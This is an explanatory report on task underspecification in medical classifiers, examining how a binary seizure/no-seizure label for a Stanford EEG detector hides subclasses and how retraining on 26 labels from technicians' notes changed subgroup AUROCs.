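# Task underspecification in clinical classifiers: when one binary label covers different clinical states

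## What a yes-or-no label leaves out

An electroencephalogram (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Neurologists use it to diagnose epilepsy and to find seizures in critically ill patients who show no outward signs. Long recordings take experts a lot of time to read, so researchers have built classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples, to do part of the work. The simplest kind labels a short EEG clip as either "seizure" or "no seizure". Task underspecification is a suspected weakness of this design. The label "no seizure" lumps together many different things that an expert reader has to recognise. The same worry applies to other medical classifiers that learn from a yes-or-no label, such as "fracture" or "malignant".

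The order in which instructors teach EEG reading gives some idea of how much the label omits. *How to Read an EEG* (Butler, Marcinski Nascimento and colleagues, 2025) begins with the machine's settings and filters. Trainees then use the video and the technologist's notes to work out how conscious the patient is, and describe the background rhythm. Next they learn normal variants and artefacts, then abnormalities between seizures, and seizures themselves. Finally, they interpret all of this in light of the patient's clinical situation.

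Clinically, a seizure is a temporary episode of signs or symptoms caused by excessive or synchronised activity of brain cells. That definition does not mention the EEG. EEG recordings have a separate, purely electrical criterion, which Alcala‐Zermeno, Katyal and colleagues (2025), in *Seminar in Epileptology*, take from the American Clinical Neurophysiology Society. Under this criterion, a pattern lasting at least ten seconds counts as a seizure if it either consists of epileptiform discharges (sharp waveforms typical of epilepsy) averaging more than 2.5 per second or clearly evolves, meaning its frequency, shape or location changes at least twice in succession.

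A spike is a single pointed wave lasting 20 to 70 milliseconds. It is the textbook epileptiform discharge, but it can appear between seizures, and even in people who have never had a seizure. Slowing is activity below about 8 cycles per second where it is not expected. Slow waves are normal in deep sleep, but in an awake adult they suggest that part or all of the brain is not working properly.

A movement artefact does not come from the brain. *Using a standalone ear-EEG device for focal-onset seizure detection* describes a patient who was typing on a phone and then shook their head. The shaking produced a rhythmic signal in the recording, and a reviewer who had only the ear device's data marked it as a seizure. *A Systematic Review of Techniques for Artifact Detection and Artifact Category Identification* lists many other sources of artefacts, including eye blinks, chewing, the heartbeat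 and mains electricity.

A seizure/no-seizure label puts spikes, slowing and head shakes in the same class as a quiet, normal recording. Spikes and slowing are "benign abnormalities" only compared with a seizure. Alcala‐Zermeno and colleagues report that epileptiform discharges after a first seizure are associated with a more than 60% risk of another within ten years, and that continuous slowing in one region often means a structural lesion such as a tumour. Normal recordings also vary, and some contain healthy waveforms that look epileptiform, which *Overcoming traps and pitfalls leading to misinterpretation of normal EEG variants* discusses. Alcala‐Zermeno and colleagues consider mislabelling normal findings as abnormal a more common and more troublesome error than missing epilepsy, because the resulting unnecessary treatment can take years to undo.

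### Task underspecification and its neighbours

The term comes from Saab, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards trustworthy seizure onset detection using workflow notes*, who built a seizure detector at Stanford and put it forward as a hypothesis about that detector's errors. Task underspecification means that the training label leaves out distinctions that a clinician needs in order to do the task well. (A warning about vocabulary: Saab and colleagues count spikes among "non-epileptiform abnormalities", while in standard usage a spike is epileptiform by definition.)

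One objection to the hypothesis is that a binary label can be correct without distinguishing every clinical state. "No seizure" accurately describes a clip with a spike in it, and a model that separated seizures from everything else would score perfectly on the binary label without identifying spikes. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, training on coarse or fine labels would produce the same probability of seizure for each clip, though fine labels would also produce probabilities for the other states. Any harm from the coarse label must therefore come from limited data, a limited model, or training that settles on a solution that works well on average but poorly in some cases. Whether this happens, and how often, is an empirical question.

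D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, had already used "underspecification" to describe a different problem, in the training pipeline, which is the whole procedure that turns data into a model. A pipeline is underspecified when it can return many models that score equally well on held-out data from the same source. These models can behave very differently in use. Similarly, a system of equations with more unknowns than equations can have many solutions and no basis for choosing among them. Which model the pipeline returns can depend on something as arbitrary as the random seed that sets a network's starting weights. To detect this, D'Amour and colleagues train the same model repeatedly and run each copy through a stress test, such as scoring it separately on each group of patients. The pipeline is underspecified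 if the copies score equally well on the ordinary test but their stress test results vary widely.

That test also shows how the two ideas come apart. Ten seizure detectors trained from ten seeds might all raise alarms on the same head shakes. The label could well be at fault there, but the scatter that D'Amour and colleagues look for would be missing. And a dataset with twenty carefully chosen labels can still yield ten models that tie at the hospital where they were trained and disagree at the next one. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, have a broader term, the "underspecification gap", for the difference between the information a dataset provides and the information needed to perform a task as desired; a missing subclass label would fall within it. (The word has a further life in work on AI agents, where *LHAW* (2026) applies it to information missing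 from a user's instructions.)

Hidden stratification is performance that differs between subclasses the labels do not record, whatever the cause. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) first used the term for the unrecognised subsets themselves, in their X-ray study *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. A year later, Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) used it in *No Subclass Left Behind* for the uneven performance across those subsets, and later work has mostly kept that meaning. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026), for example, uses the term for drops in performance caused by signal characteristics that no clinical record mentions. The difference matters when the term is used as an explanation. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) says that hidden stratification "explains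 why" imaging systems do well on average and fail on meaningful subsets. The original meaning might help explain this, but the later one only restates that the systems fail on those subsets.

### How an average hides a subclass

The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-event cases that the model flags as events. If the non-event class has several subclasses, the overall rate is a weighted average:

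$$\text{FPR} = \sum_k \pi_k \, \text{FPR}_k$$

Here $\pi_k$ is subclass $k$'s share of all non-event cases and $\text{FPR}_k$ is the false positive rate within it. A large, easy subclass can therefore keep the overall rate low almost regardless of the rates in the small ones.

The following table uses invented numbers for one detector in two places, a general recording service and a ward where patients move more and abnormal EEGs are more common. The detector's error rate on each subclass is the same in both places.

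| Non-seizure subclass | FPR | Clips, general service | False alarms | Clips, ward | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1% | 900 | 9 | 600 | 6 |
| Artefact | 20% | 60 | 12 | 200 | 40 |
| Benign abnormality | 30% | 40 | 12 | 200 | 60 |
| Total | | 1,000 | 33 | 1,000 | 106 |

In the general service the overall FPR is 3.3%, but 24 of the 33 false alarms come from a tenth of the clips. On the ward, the same model has an FPR of 10.6%. If each clip lasts a minute, staff go from one false alarm every half hour to one every nine or ten minutes. The ward is invented but plausible. *Quantitative artifact reduction and pharmacologic paralysis improve detection of EEG epileptiform activity* describes critically ill patients whose tremors, stiffening and muscle jerks often obscure the recording, so much that some hospitals selectively use paralysing drugs to see the brain activity underneath.

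The other common measure, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), behaves the same way. It is the probability that a random event case scores higher than a random non-event case, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. To draw a random non-event case is to draw a subclass first and then a case from it, which gives

$$\text{AUROC} = \sum_k \pi_k \, \text{AUROC}_k$$

where $\text{AUROC}_k$ compares events with subclass $k$ alone. Suppose, again by invention, that the detector reaches 0.98 against normal clips, 0.85 against artefacts and 0.80 against benign abnormalities. Its overall AUROC is 0.965 in the general service and 0.918 on the ward. Events split up in the same fashion, so a common, obvious type of seizure can cover for a rare and subtle one.

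AUROC does not depend on the base rate, the proportion of cases that are events, so people often recommend it for comparing groups. Sutariya and Petersen (2025) make this point in *meval*, a statistical toolbox for such comparisons. But AUROC does depend on the mixture inside the non-event class, as the invented ward shows. It can also fail to reflect a real difference between groups. When Sutariya and Petersen tested a chest X-ray model, racial groups differed significantly in specificity (one minus the FPR) for the label "No finding", but their AUROCs did not differ significantly. This can happen because AUROC depends only on the ranking of cases within a group. If every score in one group rises by the same amount, the ranking does not change, but more of that group's non-events cross a threshold that all groups share.

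So a performance gap between two sets of patients can come entirely from a difference in their mix of subclasses. Comparing the invented ward with the general service would show a gap of 7.3 percentage points in FPR, even though the model treats artefacts the same way in both. Finding this out requires measuring performance by subclass, which a yes-or-no label doesn't record.

Comparing a classifier's accuracy across recorded attributes, usually age and sex, is a poor substitute for comparing it across clinical states. In *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025) grouped chest X-rays automatically, using the images' visual features and the classifier's predictions. Most groups had an accuracy around 90%, but some fell below 60%, lower than any group defined by the recorded attributes. The method itself produces some of this contrast, because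 a group that forms around the model's positive predictions will have low accuracy whenever the disease is rare. In the same study's skin-lesion data, one group held 721 benign and 17 malignant lesions and had an accuracy of 5%, so the model must have called nearly all of the benign ones malignant. That group is close to a list of false alarms. It is still useful, since the groups in the skin data lined up with visible features such as colour, but its accuracy gap isn't directly comparable to a gap between men and women.

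### Five possible causes of a subgroup gap

Suppose a comparison of subclasses confirms that a detector raises more false alarms on artefacts than on normal clips. The coarse label is an obvious possible cause, but every case of this kind has a coarse label, so its presence doesn't show that it caused the errors. At least five different problems could produce this pattern, and we would expect finer labels to fix only some of them.

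| Possible cause | What finer labels could be expected to do |
|---|---|
| The model never learned the separating features | Help, by rewarding it for learning them |
| A rare subclass counted for too little in training | Help, if training uses them to give the subclass more weight |
| The model used a shortcut | Help only if a label exposes the shortcut |
| The labels are wrong more often in that subgroup | Nothing, until someone corrects the errors |
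| The subclass is inherently hard | Nothing; the model needs other information |

Saab and colleagues hypothesize that a model trained on binary labels leaves some features unlearned. If a crude property, such as large rhythmic waves, separates most seizures from most normal clips, the model gains little from learning subtler ones, such as whether the rhythm evolves. A model that must also identify spikes and movement has to learn features for those too. Sohoni and colleagues observe that if two subclasses looked identical in a model's internal features, the model would have to treat them identically, and their error rates would match. This narrows the hypothesis, because a gap in error rates between artefacts and normal clips means that the model already distinguishes the two to some degree. It may still lack a feature that distinguishes artefacts from seizures, but the gap alone cannot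 show whether that feature is missing.

A classifier can fail on a rare subclass even when it has every feature it needs. Training normally minimises the average error over all examples, so a subclass that makes up 1% of the data gets about 1% of the weight. Sohoni and colleagues prove that this can cause failure, using a simple case where each example has two measurements. In the positive class, most examples sit near (4, 4) and a small fraction $\alpha$ sit near (−4, 2). In the negative class, most sit near (−4, −4) and a few near (4, −2). The second measurement alone separates the classes, because it is positive for one and negative for the other. But as $\alpha$ shrinks, a linear model that minimises average loss comes to weight the two measurements equally, because that pushes the big clusters as far as possible from the boundary. A common positive example then scores 4 + 4 = 8, while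 a rare one scores −4 + 2 = −2 and is misclassified, so accuracy on the rare subclass falls towards zero.

Group distributionally robust optimisation fixes the problem in that example by minimising the loss of the worst-performing subclass instead of the average loss. It leads to weights in the ratio −1 to 4, which give both kinds of positive example a score of 12. The method uses subclass labels to weight the training examples, but the model never has to predict them. This suggests that one could tell rarity from unlearned features by keeping the coarse label, giving the rare subclass more weight, and checking whether the gap closes. Much of the literature does not separate the two. *Smart Lies and Sharp Eyes*, a review of AI in cancer pathology, says that when labels are coarse and subclasses differ in prevalence or appearance, models may favour the majority class and fail on rare variants.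 That may well be right, but it leaves open whether the coarseness or the rarity causes the failures.

A shortcut is a feature that correlates with the label in the training data but isn't the condition itself. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-lesion classifier that relied heavily on surgical ink, which doctors had put around lesions they judged to be cancerous. An EEG detector could learn a similar shortcut. In a generalised tonic–clonic seizure, muscle artefact soon hides the brain's discharge, so a model might come to treat muscle activity as a sign of seizure and flag a patient who is chewing. Labelling the chewing clips "muscle artefact" would probably help, provided there are enough of them to break the association. Labels for spikes and slowing would help much less, just as labels for types of mole would not stop the skin-lesion classifier from relying on ink.

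Wrong labels in training data teach the model the error, and in test data they make correct answers count as mistakes, so part of a measured performance gap may come from the labels rather than the model. If the reviewer's mark on the head shake in the ear-EEG study had gone into a training set, the model would have been trained to call that artefact a seizure. A more detailed label from the same reviewer and recording would have been just as wrong.

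Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, give some reason to think that rarity, shortcuts and wrong labels can each cause an accuracy gap without the others. They identified these three as common types of failure from a survey of reported cases, then deliberately created each type in photographs, chest X-rays and EEG clips. They made a subclass rare (1–10% of its class), tied the label to an unrelated attribute, or gave a subclass extra label errors (up to 30%). They then trained a model on each dataset and kept the models whose accuracy on the chosen group was more than 10 points worse. The resulting gaps look alike, so the cause is hard to identify in real data, where nobody knows it in advance.

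Inherent hardness is error that remains however the model is trained, because the cases resemble the other class. Sohoni and colleagues treat it as a lower bound on any model's worst subclass error. Some EEG cases are hard because of a convention. Under the electrical criterion, a run of rhythmic discharges can count as a seizure if it lasts ten seconds but not if it lasts nine, although Alcala‐Zermeno and colleagues note that experts think the two share the same physiology and regard the cut-off as arbitrary. Other cases overlap in the signal itself. *Pitfalls in EEG Analysis in Patients With Nonconvulsive Status Epilepticus* reports that slow waves and repetitive movements can mislead automated analysis because they occupy similar frequency bands to seizures. The same study suggests that adding the shape of the waves to the analysis may help, in which case the difficulty came from the features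 and was not inherent. The lower bound also depends on the model's inputs. The ear device's motion sensor showed movement in step with the supposed seizure, so a clip that is ambiguous as EEG alone may be easy to classify with one more channel. A rough check for inherent hardness is whether experts given only the model's inputs make the same mistakes.

In practice, these causes occur together. Artefacts may be rare in a training set, badly labelled and hard to tell from seizures, and patient groups also overlap. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification*, a study of mammography models, examined several patient and image characteristics together because they are related. In that analysis, neither breast density nor race had a significant association with missed abnormalities, but density still affected false positives, and one kind of finding,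 architectural distortion, still raised the risk of a miss. Causes are also hard to separate when a model is retrained. If false alarms on artefacts fall after someone adds an "artefact" label, the model may have learned a new feature, given more weight to a neglected subclass, or dropped a shortcut, and the lower error rate alone is not enough to tell which.

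## A seizure detector trained on one binary label

Saab and colleagues built their detector from every EEG that Stanford Hospital and Lucile Packard Children's Hospital recorded between 2006 and 2017, except those of premature infants and patients whose heads were too small for the standard 19 electrodes. That gave them 68,920 hours from 12,297 patients, which they cut into about 4.1 million clips of 60 seconds. Each electrode takes 200 readings a second, so the model receives 12,000 × 19 numbers per clip and uses them to estimate the probability that a seizure begins during that minute.

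### Labels from technicians' notes

Paying specialists to label 4.1 million clips would have cost far too much, so Saab and colleagues used comments that hospital staff had already written, which the researchers call workflow notes. Technicians, students and fellows (doctors in specialist training) look through a recording before the diagnosing specialist does. They type short comments such as "sz" (seizure), "spike" or "mvt" (movement) at the relevant points, and the EEG software stores the time of each one. Two specialists on the team, Mohamed Taha and Christopher Lee-Messer, read the 1,000 most common comments and chose 26 attributes that are visible on an EEG and that readers use to look for seizures. They ignored comments about the equipment, such as "IMP" for a check that the electrodes are properly attached.

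Simple text patterns then turned the comments into labels. In the list that Saab and colleagues included with their preprint, the seizure pattern matches "seizure", "sz", "absence" or "spasm", and a comment made up only of x's counts as an unknown abnormality. The seizure pattern would also match "no seizure", but such cases may be few because the specialists had read the common comments first. It also merges absence seizures and spasms, which some annotators had named, into one label.

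Saab and colleagues labelled only the clip in which an event started and left later clips unlabelled unless something new happened, so the second and third minutes of a long seizure presumably went into training as negatives. The negative class would then have included normal recordings, artefacts, benign abnormalities and some seizures already under way.

The notes are also often wrong. Saab, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) measured their accuracy in *Weak supervision as an efficient approach for automated seizure detection in electroencephalography*, which introduced the method on data from the same two hospitals. Lee-Messer marked every seizure in 112 recordings and found 123. The staff's seizure notes had a precision of 0.37 (the share of notes that were right) and a recall of 0.45 (the share of seizures that had a note). This implies roughly 150 notes, of which about 95 were wrong. The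 hospitals tell technicians to flag anything doubtful, because a specialist will check it. Staff also tend to mark only some of the seizures when a recording has many. They may also have watched the patient on video, so a note can refer to a seizure that left no trace in the EEG.

Figures from Frankfurt are similar. *Prospective evaluation of interrater agreement between EEG technologists and neurophysiologists* (Beuchat, Alloussi and colleagues, 2021) compared the two groups' independent readings of 1,528 routine recordings. Technologists reported seizures in 37 recordings, and neurophysiologists agreed on only 13 of them. The neurophysiologists also found seizures in 20 recordings where the technologists had reported none.

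The Stanford training set had 25,254 clips with a seizure note. If the 2020 error rates held there, about 16,000 of those labels were wrong, so most of the "seizure" class was probably mislabeled. About 11,000 real seizure onsets would have had no note, but these would make up less than 0.3% of the negative clips.

A model can still learn from labels like these. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that clip $x$ really contains a seizure onset, $r$ the chance that staff mark a real onset, and $f$ the chance that they mark a clip without one. With enough data, a model trained on the notes learns the probability of a note:

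$$q(x) = r\,p(x) + f\,(1 - p(x)) = f + (r - f)\,p(x)$$

From the figures above, $r$ is 0.45 and $f$ is about 0.004. If both are the same for every clip, $q$ rises whenever $p$ does, so the model ranks clips in the right order and the AUROC does not fall.

But $f$ is unlikely to be the same for every clip. A technician is more likely to mistake rhythmic slow waves for a seizure than to mistake a quiet recording for one. Beuchat and colleagues found false seizure reports in 2.9% of recordings from patients with known epilepsy and 0.7% of the others. Where $f$ is high, $q$ is high too, and the model learns to raise an alarm on clips that technicians mistake for seizures. More notes of the same kind won't fix this, since they only help the model learn $f$ more exactly.

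### The model and the gain from scale

For testing, Taha and Lee-Messer labelled 37,588 clips (626 hours) from patients who do not appear in the training data. Of these clips, 1,244 (3.3%) contain seizures, compared with 0.6% of the training clips. Saab and colleagues describe the test recordings as a random selection and do not explain the difference.

The model is a state-space sequence model called S4. It updates an internal state with each new reading, $x_{k+1} = \mathbf{A}x_k + \mathbf{B}u_k$, where $u_k$ is the reading and the matrices $\mathbf{A}$ and $\mathbf{B}$ are learned in training. This lets it connect events many seconds apart. It has only about 366,000 parameters, while the network in the 2020 paper had 12.7 million. It still seems to be a reasonable choice, because it had the second-highest AUROC of six designs compared on a public benchmark from Temple University Hospital.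 S4 scored 87.7, where 100 is perfect, the best design scored 90.6, and the other four scored between 68 and 80.

Only 0.6% of clips contain a seizure onset, so a model could reach 99.4% accuracy by never raising an alarm. Saab and colleagues therefore drew positive clips more often during training, with a bias of 25 to 1. If that means each positive clip was 25 times as likely to be drawn as a negative one, about 13% of the clips the model saw were positive. They did not similarly rebalance the subclasses within the negative class. Staff noted movement in 16,806 clips and spikes in 8,942, or about 0.4% and 0.2% of the total. The true shares must be higher, since staff don't note everything, but rarity is clearly a possible cause of any trouble the model has with these subclasses.

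Saab and colleagues trained the same model twice to test whether a large, noisy training set beats a small, careful one. One copy learned from about half of the specialists' clips, which included 408 seizure onsets, and scored 73.3 ± 3.2 on held-out clips. The other learned from the notes, with 62 times as many positive labels, and scored 85.6 ± 0.9. For overall performance, the larger number of labels more than made up for their errors. This second copy is the binary model discussed below.

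A score of 85.6 is modest compared with some published figures. *Artificial Intelligence in Neurology*, a review, cites a meta-analysis with a pooled AUROC of 0.99 across 93 datasets, but warns that differences in patients and class balance, and possibly overlap between training and test patients, can inflate such numbers. The 2020 models from the same two hospitals also scored higher, with 93 for children and 94 for adults on 60-second clips, possibly because of how the negatives were chosen. In 2020 Saab and colleagues drew negatives at random from recordings without staff notes, which would leave out most of the spikes, slowing and movement that staff had noticed. If the test negatives came from the same source, the task was easier.

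### Results by patient and seizure type

Saab and colleagues then broke the binary model's AUROC down by hospital, by whether adults were in intensive care, and by the seizure's EEG pattern. Focal spike-and-wave seizures show repeated sharp discharges, each followed by a slow wave, in one part of the brain. Generalised spike-and-wave seizures show these discharges across both sides. Evolving rhythmic slowing is a run of slow waves that changes over time.

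| Group | AUROC (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| All test clips | 85.6 ± 0.9 |
| Adults | 89.4 ± 1.1 |
| Adults outside intensive care | 89.4 ± 1.7 |
| Adults in intensive care | 88.5 ± 1.2 |
| Children | 82.9 ± 1.5 |
| Evolving rhythmic slowing | 89.8 ± 3.3 |
| Generalised spike-and-wave | 85.5 ± 4.0 |
| Focal spike-and-wave | 84.3 ± 2.6 |

The 6.5-point gap between adults and children is well outside the margin of error. The 5.5-point gap between evolving slowing and focal spike-and-wave is less certain. Those two estimates are based on 81 and 181 seizures, their intervals overlap slightly, and a rough interval for the difference runs from about 1 to 10 points. All the intervals are probably a bit too narrow, because DeLong's method treats clips as independent when many come from the same patient. They also leave out the variation between training runs, which D'Amour and colleagues examined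 in their stress tests.

Saab and colleagues had named intensive care patients in advance as a group where the model might do worse, since their recordings may contain different abnormalities. A detector that confuses abnormal activity with seizures should perform worse on these patients, but the difference was 0.9 points, well within the margin of error. Seizures in intensive care may be easier to recognise, which would offset the effect of harder negatives.

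### False alarms and a corrected attribution

AUROC doesn't show how many alarms a user would have to dismiss. Kljajic (2025), in *Honest and Reliable Evaluation and Expert Equivalence Testing*, compared performance measures on real and synthetic annotations of seizures in newborns, and found that two correlation coefficients reflected performance under class imbalance better than AUROC did. The Stanford model's overall FPR was 0.08, which at one clip a minute is nearly five false alarms an hour. With seizures in 3.3% of clips, only about three in ten alarms would be real even if the model caught every seizure.

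The FPR of 0.08 is higher than the paper's stated threshold would allow on the full test set. Saab and colleagues write that they set the alarm threshold so that the share of clips the model flags matches the true share of seizures. On the full test set that would be 3.3%, so the FPR could not exceed 3.4% even if every alarm were false. The reported rate must come from a different threshold or a different selection of clips. It is safer to use these rates to compare attributes than to predict how often an alarm would sound on a ward.

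Saab and colleagues next used the notes to calculate the FPR for each attribute. It was 0.15 for clips with an unknown abnormality, nearly double the overall rate. Slowing was also among the three attributes with the highest FPRs. None of the three was an artefact, which is a little surprising because artefacts, as well as abnormalities, are central to the hypothesis.

Saab and colleagues changed their description of the attribute with the highest FPR, 0.27. In their June 2023 preprint, they gave this rate for clips with "non-seizure abnormalities". In the published version of February 2024, they assign it to "mislabeled sz", meaning clips that technicians had marked as seizures by mistake. The preprint's list of text patterns has no entry for this attribute, and a technician would be unlikely to type it in the notes. It seems to come from comparing the notes with the specialists' labels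 afterwards.

The published abstract still lacks the correction. It gives the FPR as 19 points higher on "non-epileptiform abnormalities", which is the difference between 0.27 and 0.08. For unknown abnormalities, the excess is 7 points, so a reader who relies on the abstract will think the model does far worse on abnormal clips in general than the study shows.

The new attribution also changes the likely cause. Saab and colleagues call the 0.27 unsurprising because the model learned from technicians' labels, so its errors are correlated with theirs. The model could have learned what kind of clip technicians tend to get wrong, which is the varying $f$ in the equation above, but it cannot have memorised these particular mistakes, since the test patients were not in the training data. Finer labels from the same technicians would not obviously fix this problem.

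Wrong training labels may not be the full explanation either. These clips were grouped together because a trained person mistook them for seizures, so they probably resemble seizures more than most clips do and might be hard for any detector to classify. Some may even be seizures. In *Assessing the performance of artificial intelligence in detecting electrographic status epilepticus*, Alsherbini, Armenta Salas and colleagues (2026) had at least five experts read each of 604 EEGs, looking for very prolonged or frequent seizures. The number of positive cases ranged from 4 to 18, depending on which three experts formed the majority. Those experts worked with fewer electrodes than usual and had no clinical information, and several members of the team work for the company that makes the detector in the study. A test set labeled by two readers will contain some labels that another pair would have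 reversed.

The model did not flag the other 73% of these clips, and on most of them it was right where the technician had been wrong.

Comparing the model with the copy trained on 408 expert-labelled onsets could help separate these explanations, because that copy had the same coarse label but none of the technicians' errors. If it raised just as many false alarms on the "mislabeled sz" clips, the technicians' errors would be a less likely cause. However, its much lower accuracy would make the result hard to interpret, and Saab and colleagues compare the two copies only on overall AUROC.

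### The hypothesis and the gaps it can explain

Saab and colleagues attribute the uneven results to task underspecification. They suggest that a model trained only on a binary label never learns to distinguish normal activity, abnormal activity that looks like a seizure, and real seizures, as expert readers learn to do in their training.

The paper first applies its hypothesis to all the gaps: those between children and adults, those between seizure types, and the false alarms. In the closing discussion, the "core hypothesis" covers only false alarms on abnormal clips that are not seizures. Saab's (2023) doctoral thesis, *Towards cost-effective and trustworthy healthcare machine learning*, which includes this work, describes the problem as low "task specificity" and connects it to models that rely on features that do not generalise. That is closer to the shortcut explanation than to the idea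 that the model failed to learn something.

The narrow version fits the false alarms on unknown abnormalities and slowing, since the model mistakes slowing for seizures more often than it does most other kinds of clips. But rarity and label errors would produce the same pattern. The slowing clips themselves may also be hard to tell apart from seizures, because one seizure type in the test set consists of slow waves.

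In their 2020 paper, Saab and colleagues examined individual errors of a seizure detector for children, which worked on 12-second clips and was also trained on only a binary label. One false alarm came from a clip showing rhythmic activity with several features of a seizure. The specialist ruled out a seizure because the patient showed no outward signs, the pattern did not evolve over a longer stretch, and it resembled the patient's activity between seizures. Most of that information was outside the clip, so no label on the clip could have supplied it. In another example, the model correctly dismissed a recording full of rhythmic artefact and mains interference that Persyst, a widely used commercial detector, had flagged as a seizure. The model had no artefact label, but it had seen enough artefacts among its negative examples to learn that they were not seizures. A binary label is evidently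 enough for this at least some of the time.

The gap between seizure types is harder to attribute to missing detail in the "no seizure" label. If the negatives are the same for each type, a lower AUROC for focal spike-and-wave means the model gives those seizures lower scores. The hypothesis could extend to the "seizure" label, which is also coarse. But the 26 attributes from the notes do not include seizure types, so labels of that kind could help only indirectly, for example by helping the model recognize spikes.

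The connection is even less direct for the gap between children and adults. Neither group lacks a label that the other has. The hypothesis could explain the gap if children's recordings contain more of the confusing negatives, or if recognising seizures in children depends more on features that the model does not learn from the binary label. False alarm rates by attribute within each hospital would help check the first possibility, but Saab and colleagues report results by hospital and by attribute only separately.

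The 2020 paper gives other explanations for differences between the age groups. Evolving slowing, the seizure type on which the later model did best, is more common in adults. This can hardly explain the whole age gap, which is 6.5 points, because the gap between the best and worst seizure types is only 5.5. Children's heads are also smaller, which changes the signal. Finally, the two hospitals had different mixtures of staff writing the notes, so the children's labels may have been worse.

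Children's EEGs do not seem to be inherently harder to classify. When Saab and colleagues trained separate models for children and adults in 2020, the two scored nearly the same on 60-second clips, and on 12-second clips the children's model scored 91 and the adult model 82. *Deep learning-based real-time seizure detection and multi-seizure classification on pediatric EEG* reports an AUROC of 0.98 at one hospital for a detector for children alone, although about half of the 199 patients there belonged to a normal group, which probably made the negatives easier. Models were less accurate on the age group they were not trained on. On 60-second clips, the adult model scored 14 points lower on children, and the children's model 7 points lower on adults. A single model for both groups may therefore have trouble because seizures look different at different ages. If so, giving the model the patient's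 age might help as much as giving it information about spikes and movement.

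## The same detector retrained on 26 labels

Saab and colleagues tested their hypothesis by changing the labels and keeping almost everything else the same. They trained a second copy of the detector, with the same S4 design and on the same clips, to recognise 26 attributes from the staff's notes instead of seizure onset alone. The extra outputs increased its size from 366,000 parameters to 379,000. In testing, they used only its seizure output, so both models produced one seizure score per clip and any difference in accuracy must come from training.

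The extra labels required no new annotation, because they came from comments hospital staff had already typed. Some labels describe brain activity, such as spikes, slowing and bursts. Others describe artefacts (movement, tapping, the heartbeat), the patient's state (awake, drowsy, eyes closed) or routine parts of the test, such as flashing lights and deliberate overbreathing. A few are vague, such as "suspicion in left hemisphere", which covers comments made up only of L's.

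### How the 26 outputs fit together

Saab and colleagues write that the model's last step is a softmax, and that they trained every model with the cross-entropy loss. A softmax turns the raw scores $z_1, \dots, z_{26}$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{26} e^{z_j}}$$

The softmax scores always add up to 1, so a higher score for one label leaves less for the others. That suits classes that exclude one another, but a patient can have a seizure and move at the same time. Multilabel models usually apply a separate sigmoid to each output, $1/(1+e^{-z_i})$, which lets one clip score high for both seizure and movement. The paper does not explain how the softmax handles a clip with two labels.

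If training gave both labels equal weight, the loss would be lowest when each had a probability of 0.5. A seizure with a movement note would then have a target of 0.5, and a seizure without one would have a target of 1, which would make the multilabel model's ranking less accurate. But competition between the labels could also reduce false alarms directly, because a higher movement score lowers the probability of seizure even if the model has learned nothing new about seizures.

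It is also unclear how the detector handles clips without any note. They probably make up most of the training set, and a softmax has to distribute their probability among the available classes. A "none of these" class would solve this problem. It might also explain why there are 26 labels when the preprint lists only 25 text patterns, including seizure.

The sampling for the multilabel model is also unclear. For the binary model, Saab and colleagues drew positive clips with a bias of 25 to 1. For the multilabel model, "positive" could mean a clip with a seizure note or a clip with any of the notes. If it means seizures only, a training round of 150,000 clips would contain fewer than 300 with a spike note. If it means any note, then spikes, slowing and movement would appear far more often, and the experiment would have changed the mix of training examples as well as the labels. Part of the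 gain could then come from showing the model these rare subclasses more often, which is possible without giving it their labels.

### Results by group and by set of labels

Saab and colleagues also trained two versions with fewer labels, one on seizures, spikes and slowing, and the other on what they call the abnormal attributes. The table gives the AUROC of all four models, with 95% intervals, and the p-value comparing the full multilabel model with the binary one.

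| Group | Seizure only | With spikes and slowing | With abnormal attributes | All 26 | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All test clips | 85.6 ± 0.9 | 88.4 ± 1.0 | 91.4 ± 0.9 | 91.5 ± 0.9 | < 0.001 |
| Adults | 89.4 ± 1.1 | 89.6 ± 1.5 | 92.8 ± 1.0 | 92.7 ± 1.1 | < 0.001 |
| Adults outside intensive care | 89.4 ± 1.7 | 88.7 ± 2.5 | 91.1 ± 1.7 | 91.7 ± 1.7 | 0.036 |
| Adults in intensive care | 88.5 ± 1.2 | 91.2 ± 1.5 | 94.7 ± 1.1 | 94.0 ± 1.2 | < 0.001 |
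| Children | 82.9 ± 1.5 | 87.8 ± 1.5 | 90.7 ± 1.4 | 91.2 ± 1.3 | < 0.001 |
| Focal spike-and-wave | 84.3 ± 2.6 | 89.4 ± 2.4 | 90.9 ± 2.0 | 92.0 ± 1.7 | < 0.001 |
| Evolving rhythmic slowing | 89.8 ± 3.3 | 91.4 ± 4.1 | 94.8 ± 2.3 | 93.2 ± 3.0 | 0.10 |
| Generalised spike-and-wave | 85.5 ± 4.0 | 73.7 ± 7.5 | 89.9 ± 3.5 | 90.0 ± 4.3 | 0.11 |

Overall AUROC rose by 5.9 points, and the groups where the binary model did worst improved most. The gap between adults and children shrank from 6.5 points to 1.5, which is within the margin of error. The gap between evolving slowing and focal spike-and-wave shrank from 5.5 to 1.2.

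Two seizure types had no significant gain, probably because the test set has only 81 seizures with evolving slowing and 53 with generalised spike-and-wave. Their estimated gains, 3.4 and 4.5 points, are slightly larger than the 3.3-point gain for adults, which is highly significant.

The intensive care results are some of the better evidence for the hypothesis. The detector improved by 5.5 points on adults in intensive care and by 2.3 points on other adults. If intensive care recordings contain more abnormal activity that is not a seizure, a model that has learned to recognise such activity should improve most on them.

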